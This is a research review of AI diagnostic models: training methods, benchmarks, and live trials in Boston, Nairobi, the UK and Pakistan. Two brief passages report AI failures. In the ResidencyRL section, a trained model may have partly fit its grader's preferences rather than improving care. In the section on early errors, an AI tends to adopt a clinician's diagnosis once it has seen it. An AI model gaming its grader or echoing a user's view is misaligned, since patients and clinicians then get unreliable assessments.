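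Suppose the model is choosing between a CT scan and a repeat blood count for the invented woman. Three of the four continuations after the scan end in the right diagnosis, compared with one of the four after the blood count. Subtracting 0.10 for the scan and 0.05 for the blood count leaves averages of 0.65 and 0.20. The mean of the two is 0.425, so the scan scores +0.225 and the blood count −0.225. No doctor has to label the steps, which matters because doctors often disagree about the best next test.

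Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 23,377 MIMIC-IV cases. They then tested it on other MIMIC-IV cases, on a public set of Chinese hospital cases called ClinicalBench, and on 952 patients from a partner hospital. The costs are averages over the three sets:

| Model | MIMIC-IV | ClinicalBench | Partner hospital | Cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 32.4% | 44.9% | 26.0% | $32 |
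| The same, rewarded for the diagnosis only | 47.3% | 51.7% | 29.4% | $40 |
| The same, with CDPR | 53.1% | 59.1% | 30.1% | $24 |
| DiagAgent-14B | 41.3% | 50.7% | 34.2% | $216 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 56.0% | 37.0% | $50 |

On MIMIC-IV, most of the gain came from training with the simple reward, and CDPR added another 6 points while cutting the cost of tests. With the deduction for price, the model ordered about as many tests as without it but chose cheaper ones, spending $37 per MIMIC-IV case instead of $79.

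The training carried over to ClinicalBench but hardly at all to the partner hospital, where the extra credit for single tests gained 0.7 points, or about six patients. GPT-5.4, with no special training, did much better there. The trained model ordered only 1.2 tests per patient there, which may be too few for complicated cases. DiagAgent ordered 5.3 and was 4 points more accurate, but cost about $247 more per patient. Peng and colleagues consider the cheaper model the better value, but DiagAgent's extra cost comes to about $5,900 for each additional correct diagnosis, which many hospitals would pay.

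The table also shows how DiagAgent does outside DiagGym, since here a model gets a result only if the test is on the patient's own list. Its accuracy on MIMIC-IV cases was 41.3%, compared with 62.7% in DiagGym, and it no longer beat the best general models. The cases and grading may differ between the studies, and Peng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result suggests that much of DiagAgent's lead depended on its simulator.

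### Learning from imperfect workups

*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence in one respect, because a clinician checked the workups without knowing which model had produced them. Hsu and colleagues turned 2,896 published case reports into practice cases in which any test not mentioned in the report comes back as unavailable. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, worked through these cases many times. The researchers kept the attempts, or parts of attempts, in which the leading diagnosis ended at least as close to the truth as it started. They also removed steps after which the list of diagnoses changed for reasons unrelated to the tests just ordered. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on the remaining 32,681 examples.

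The model's accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on MedR-Bench, a benchmark by another team, and from 46% to 69% on 300 rare-disease cases. The clinician reviewed 100 of the rare cases and judged the model's diagnosis correct in 66%, up from 44% before training. The share of redundant tests fell from 49% to 18%. These were new patients, but the test results still came from written case material.

Hsu and colleagues also tried training on ideal workups reconstructed from the case reports, in which every test returns a useful result. The model learned the format of a workup but diagnosed no better than the untrained model with a structured prompt, and it tended to get stuck when a case departed from the ideal path. These results suggest that models need practice with missing results and dead ends.

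### Training a recent model

The models trained for this so far are small. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented consultations of up to 60 turns. In some, the simulated patient withholds a decisive fact. For example, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill". If the model asks for its name, she says lisinopril, which can cause such swelling. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the whole consultation. The management plan counts most, followed by the diagnosis, and points are deducted for dangerous omissions.

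Liévin and colleagues tested the result on several benchmarks that they had not used in training:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE's three-visit scenarios, management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| AMIE's three-visit scenarios, diagnosis and management | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, diagnosis after a consultation | 58.1% | 62.8% |

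Only the first of these gains was statistically significant. The AMIE scores also came from the same model that served as grader during training, so the trained model may partly have learned what that grader scores highly. Physicians' judgments avoid this problem. In 97 other cases, physicians who did not know which model was which preferred the trained one 87.6% of the time, mainly because it collected more complete information.

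CRAFT-MD also shows that training did little to reduce the drop in the model's score when it has to ask questions instead of reading the complete case. With the complete case, the model scored 81.3% before training and 84.5% after. When it had to conduct the consultation, it scored 23 points lower than that before training and 22 points lower after.

The trained model still had serious failures. In 200 difficult consultations, where patients played down emergencies or tried to mislead it, it missed warning signs in 31.5%, down from 45.5% before training, and left out a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%. It did not improve at recognizing urgency, rating 4.5% of patients as less urgent than they were, compared with 4.0% before training.

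### A probability model beside the language model

Another approach lets a program do the Bayesian arithmetic. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called CaRDI. The language model makes a first guess from the opening information and words the questions, while the program decides what to ask and when to stop. The likelihoods come from a table of how often each finding occurs with each disease, counted from training patients.

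In one step of its loop, with invented figures, the program might give the breathless woman a 50% probability of pneumonia, 30% of embolism and 20% of a strained muscle. If it stopped now, it would report pneumonia first and list the other two. The risk of stopping is the average of the probability that the leading diagnosis is wrong and the share of plausible diseases missing from the list, with severe ones counting double. No plausible disease is missing here, so the risk is (0.50 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

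The program then evaluates whether to ask if one leg is swollen. With the same invented rates as before (30 in 100 patients with an embolism, 5 in 100 without), the probability of a yes is 12.5%. By Bayes' rule, a yes would raise the probability of embolism to 72%, and a no would raise the probability of pneumonia to 54%. The risk would fall to 0.14 after a yes or 0.23 after a no, for an expected risk of about 0.22. The question is worth asking if the penalty for asking it, on the same scale, is below 0.03. The program compares other questions in the same way, looking several steps ahead, and either asks the best one or stops. If it asks one, it uses the patient's answer to update the probabilities and repeats the process.

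Severity affects the risk through the second number. If the report left out the embolism, 46% of the weighted list would be missing and the risk would be 0.48, almost double. A question can therefore be useful if it shows whether a dangerous disease should stay on the list, even if the leading diagnosis does not change. The real system keeps separate probabilities for the leading diagnosis and for the list. It also adds a safety margin, measured on other patients, because early estimates of risk tend to be too low. The actual loss exceeded the estimate in 37% of cases without the margin and in 7% with it.

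On 490 patients from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic cases with 49 possible diseases, CaRDI put the right diagnosis first in about 96% of cases, after 3.6 questions on average. The best method that only tries to reduce uncertainty reached 87.4% with 4.0 questions. CaRDI's results were nearly the same with three different language models, so its performance probably came mostly from the table of frequencies. That table came from the same synthetic collection as the test patients, and no hospital has a table that fits its patients so well.

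Much of the reduction in CaRDI's risk scores also comes from listing more diagnoses. It returned 15 on average, compared with 4 for a rival method. When both returned three diagnoses, CaRDI's average loss was only about 13% lower.

MediQ, a set of exam-style cases with four answer options, is a harder test because the language model has to rescore the options after every answer. CaRDI scored 66.9% on it and the best competing method scored 63.5%, with each asking about six questions. Zhou and colleagues have not tested CaRDI in free conversation with patients, and they acknowledge that the safety margin may not hold when the questions differ from those used to measure it.

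### Expert discussions in the prompt

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CaBot, a system that changes only what the model reads. It draws on case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923, in which an expert reasons aloud about a difficult patient. For each new case, CaBot finds the two most similar published cases and adds the experts' discussions of them to the prompt as examples of style and reasoning. It can then search 1.6 million abstracts up to 25 times before writing its own discussion.

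Five physicians compared CaBot's discussions with the originals without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 26% of trials and rated CaBot's discussions higher on quality. CaBot correctly answered 81% of the text questions in a benchmark built from the same conferences, compared with 76% for OpenAI's o3, the model it runs on.

Much of that 5-point gain has little to do with reasoning. One of the text tasks is to find the article that supports a medical claim. CaBot's search tool doubled the score on that task, from 27% to 54% of 659 questions, or about 178 more correct answers. The text tasks have roughly 3,300 to 5,900 questions in all, depending on which tasks the average includes, so this task alone would raise the average by 3 to 5 points.

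Buckley and colleagues also tested CaBot on cases from outside the journal, using referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. Running on GPT-5.4, it named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases and ranked it first in 35. Only 26 of the patients had a diagnosis from the full evaluation, and for the others the reference answer was the specialists' leading suspected diagnosis. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named it in 8. There are no results for GPT-5.4 alone, so none of this performance can be attributed to the expert examples. CaBot also read each case all at once, so the study does not show whether expert examples help a model revise its judgment.

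### Newer models without special methods

General models have improved by about as much as many of these remedies are meant to improve them. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 71% on MedR-Bench and 67% on the rare diseases. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 81% and 82%, higher than the specially trained small model on both.

Before Liévin and colleagues trained it, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19 points higher on AgentClinic's exam cases than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that was the best in the original AgentClinic study. Their training added 4 points. The two studies may have run the simulation differently, and newer models are more likely to have seen public cases in training.

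Newer models also seem to gain more from additional evidence. Buckley and colleagues split 377 conference cases into events and asked o3 and the older GPT-4o for a list of diagnoses after each one. After the first event, o3's list included the right diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth, o3's accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15.

Progress is uneven across developers, however. *KlinikeBench* (2026) compares a consultation with a single prompt that contains all the intake information. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.4 points higher in the consultation, GPT-5.4-mini 8.7 points and GPT-5.4 12.9 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also a recent model, scored 63.9% with the single prompt but 29.4% in the consultation. A strict pass requires more than the right diagnosis, and even the newest models usually fail. With step limits ranging from 32 to none, GPT-6 Astra passed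 28% to 36% of the time and Claude Opus 5 passed 34% to 40%. More steps did not consistently help, so running out of steps is not the main reason for failure.

In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test on long patient records, the top four of ten models scored within 0.06 of each other on a diagnosis measure that gives more weight to severe diseases. The researchers conclude that recent progress has not yet produced measurable gains in diagnosis among the leading models. Showing that would require comparing these models with their predecessors, because models can all improve and still have similar scores.

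### What no remedy has shown

None of these studies put a wrong earlier assessment in a model's context and showed that the remedy helped the model abandon it. Liévin and colleagues describe their results as a reduction in premature closure, but longer consultations and fewer missed warning signs are only indirect evidence of that, because a model can ask more questions and still interpret every answer as support for its first idea.

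None of these studies has taught a model to learn from the effects of its own treatment. The ResidencyRL simulator does not model what a prescribed drug does to the patient, and DiagAgent was trained only to diagnose. In one case, DiagAgent ordered the right tests and diagnosed a woman's ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), but it did not call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons, even though she was in danger.

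It is also unclear whether training would add much to the strongest models of late 2026. Peng and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters, Hsu and colleagues used models with at most 27 billion, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is a light model. All the training used simulated patients, and none of the trained models has yet followed a real patient.

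## What happens with real patients and clinicians?

General-purpose models have already been used in real cases before the outcome was known, always with a clinician making the final decisions. A few studies of these cases can be compared with simulations of the same system or task to see how well results from invented patients apply to real ones.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

AMIE, the Google system that managed three visits with actors, was tested with real patients in 2025. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults who had booked an urgent visit at a Boston primary care clinic for a single complaint. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a text chat with AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.5. AMIE took the history, then named possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.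 A physician watched every chat on a shared screen and could stop it. The clinic's doctor received the transcript and a summary, saw the patient and made all the decisions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats improved anyone's care.

Two patients missed their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts of the other 98, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list contained that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients and at the top for 55 (56%).

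Some of this agreement may be circular. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the reference answer was often the judgment of the clinic doctor, who may have already read AMIE's list. Doctors returned surveys on 60 visits and had read the transcript or summary for 44 of them. In 25 of those 44, they thought reading it had probably or definitely changed what they did. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the patients without a confirming test, which would be expected if its list had influenced the doctors, though these may also have been simpler cases. Its accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed.

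Physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing the source of each. They rated the lists of diagnoses as equal for 67 patients. They preferred the doctor's plan for 26 patients and AMIE's for 25, and found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The Boston doctors could examine the patient, open the chart and read AMIE's transcript, while the doctors AMIE had beaten in the simulations had to work by text chat. Part of AMIE's lead in the simulations therefore probably came from the restrictions on the doctors. Real patients also rated the conversations lower than actors had, particularly on trust.

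AMIE gives each diagnosis on its running list a probability, so Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues could track its accuracy and confidence from turn to turn. In the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis at the top of the list, its accuracy was high from the start and rose as the patient said more. In the other 43, its accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start, but its confidence rose just as it did in the successful ones.

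Part of this contrast arises because the researchers used the final result to decide which conversations counted as successful. In 33 of the 43 "unsuccessful" conversations, the right diagnosis was on the list but not first, and some of those patients may have needed a blood test more than another question. The finding about confidence is harder to dismiss. A doctor could not have used AMIE's probabilities to tell which of its diagnoses to trust.

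No supervisor had to stop a chat, but three added a remark, in one case because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone without a computer, so it did not test whether AMIE would recognize a patient in danger.

### A check at each step of the visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool runs in the background of the electronic health record and reviews the notes each time the officer finishes a section, from the complaint and vital signs through the history, tests and diagnosis to the treatment. Green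 means no concern, and yellow offers advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can overrule it. This is close to staged disclosure in real care, except that the model sees only what the officer has typed.

The timing of the alerts mattered. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda therefore moved the check earlier, to when the officer leaves a field in the record, before anyone has committed to the plan.

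The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians read visit notes and marked errors. Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which together imply roughly these rates:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, with tool |
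|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 55% | 48% |

Errors remained common with the tool. Because the reviewers could judge only what the officers had written, some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. A prompt to record a missing detail removes an "error" even if the officer had already asked about it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, carried out the study.

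### Better notes, similar recovery

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It is one of the first trials to measure whether generative AI improves patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The officers still made the final decisions. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

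Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it. The result rules out a large benefit within two weeks, but a small one is still possible. Nearly all the patients recovered with or without the tool, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

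As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of officers who had the tool. But the researchers detected no change in several decisions they measured directly, including the correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure. This suggests that part of the gain was in documentation.

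The trial also shows that officers often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of visits. Sometimes an alert did change a child's care. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

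Getting clinicians to use a tool can be difficult. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The paper follows DECIDE-AI, a guideline for small, early studies of such tools. According to *Nature Medicine*'s summary, the hospital introduced SHAKED safely, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks. Experiments that replay emergency records can't reveal this problem, because nobody in them has to choose to open the tool during a busy shift. A pilot like this can't show whether the advice helped patients.

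### People using a model on their own

In Boston and Nairobi, a clinician stood between the model and the patient's care. Bean and colleagues tested what happens without one, in their study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Each participant imagined being the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly gave participants GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or told them to use whatever they normally would, such as a web search. The table also shows how the models did alone and with the simulated users who took the participants' place:

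| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used their normal methods chose the right course of action about as often as people who used a model. The normal-methods group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

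Bean and colleagues found that conversations went wrong at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those people gave more information later. People then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions on people's final lists were correct. In two transcripts, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

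Simulated users scored higher than real people, and their scores gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing an action. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores showed no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate relationship, but the data don't support using simulated users as a substitute for real ones. Exam questions were no better as a guide. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

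The participants in the UK study were healthy and read their symptoms off a page, and the models date from 2024. People in pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The chatbots also mostly responded to what people chose to say, whereas AMIE leads the interview. The Boston result suggests that real patients can give a model the information it needs if it asks them well. But the Boston patients saw a doctor within days, so nobody knows whether they could have acted correctly on AMIE's list alone. Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the UK study, argues in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2026) that such systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new drugs need clinical trials.

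### Flawed advice to trained physicians

In a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians filter out a model's mistakes. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians could get accurate suggestions on every case. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

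*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and supported this with a test result that did not appear in the case.

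Physicians given flawed AI suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate ones. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the whole difference came from those cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower. Because the trial had no group without AI, the gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the absence of good advice, and it does not show that the physicians would have done better alone. The trial also does not show how much the course helped, since everyone took it.

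The Penda officers often failed to act on good advice, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse when the advice was bad. The two groups differ in training and setting, but neither result supports the assumption that a clinician in charge will reliably keep the model's good suggestions and reject the bad ones.

### When an early error stays in the record

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had the complete case, including the antibody results that contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In an unfolding case, a doctor can make a wrong diagnosis days before the result that contradicts it. By the time the result arrives, the doctor may have explained the diagnosis to the patient and started treatment, which makes it harder to take back, as Penda found.

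The doctor can also pass the error back to the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues worked with 70 clinicians to test a system in which the clinician and the AI each assess a case before the AI combines the two assessments. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' reasoning scores were similar whether the AI gave its opinion first (85%) or second (82%). In a closer analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but the overlap was complete in only 3% when the AI went first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a model can agree with a doctor partly because it has seen the doctor's answer.

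The two effects could combine in the case of the invented woman with the swollen calf. On Monday, a model writes "probable pulmonary embolism". On Tuesday, a doctor reads this and writes the same diagnosis in her own note. On Wednesday, the scan is clear, and the model rereads the record. The findings alone now give a probability of 13%, or odds of 0.15. If the model treats the two notes as separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 0.15 × 3 × 3 = 1.35 and the probability 57%, enough to keep the patient on a blood thinner she does not need. The correct ratio for each note is 1, since neither adds a finding.

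There is evidence for each link in this chain. For example, Zeng and Zhang found that a small model's estimates shifted towards an earlier estimate placed in its context. Nobody has tested the whole chain, so the size of the overall effect is unknown. A decisive result may often break the chain, since models usually recognize such results. Bihorac suggests that a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool should have the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and then watch what happens when they disagree. In a long case, they would need to record their impressions separately at every new assessment.

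### What the live studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies measured how patients fared over a full course of care. The Penda trial followed patients for 14 days, and 60% of them had fevers or infections, most of which get better quickly. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues looked at eight weeks of records, but only to establish the diagnosis, and did not compare recovery between patients who had used AMIE and patients who had not.

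The model was also involved only briefly in each case. AMIE had one conversation with each patient, and AI Consult checked several steps of a visit that typically lasted 11 minutes. Neither study had the model reconsider its assessment at a later visit, after a treatment had failed or a test had contradicted it. Neither used a model to follow a patient through days on a hospital ward or years of a chronic disease.

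An independent review found no link between AI Consult and any of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. None of the live studies followed a wrong suggestion to see whether a clinician caught it, how long that took and what happened to the patient in the meantime.

The models in the Boston and Nairobi studies, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o, are well behind those of December 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better, but better reasoning alone would not solve the problems in their trial, where officers left much of the good advice unused and nearly all patients recovered with or without it.
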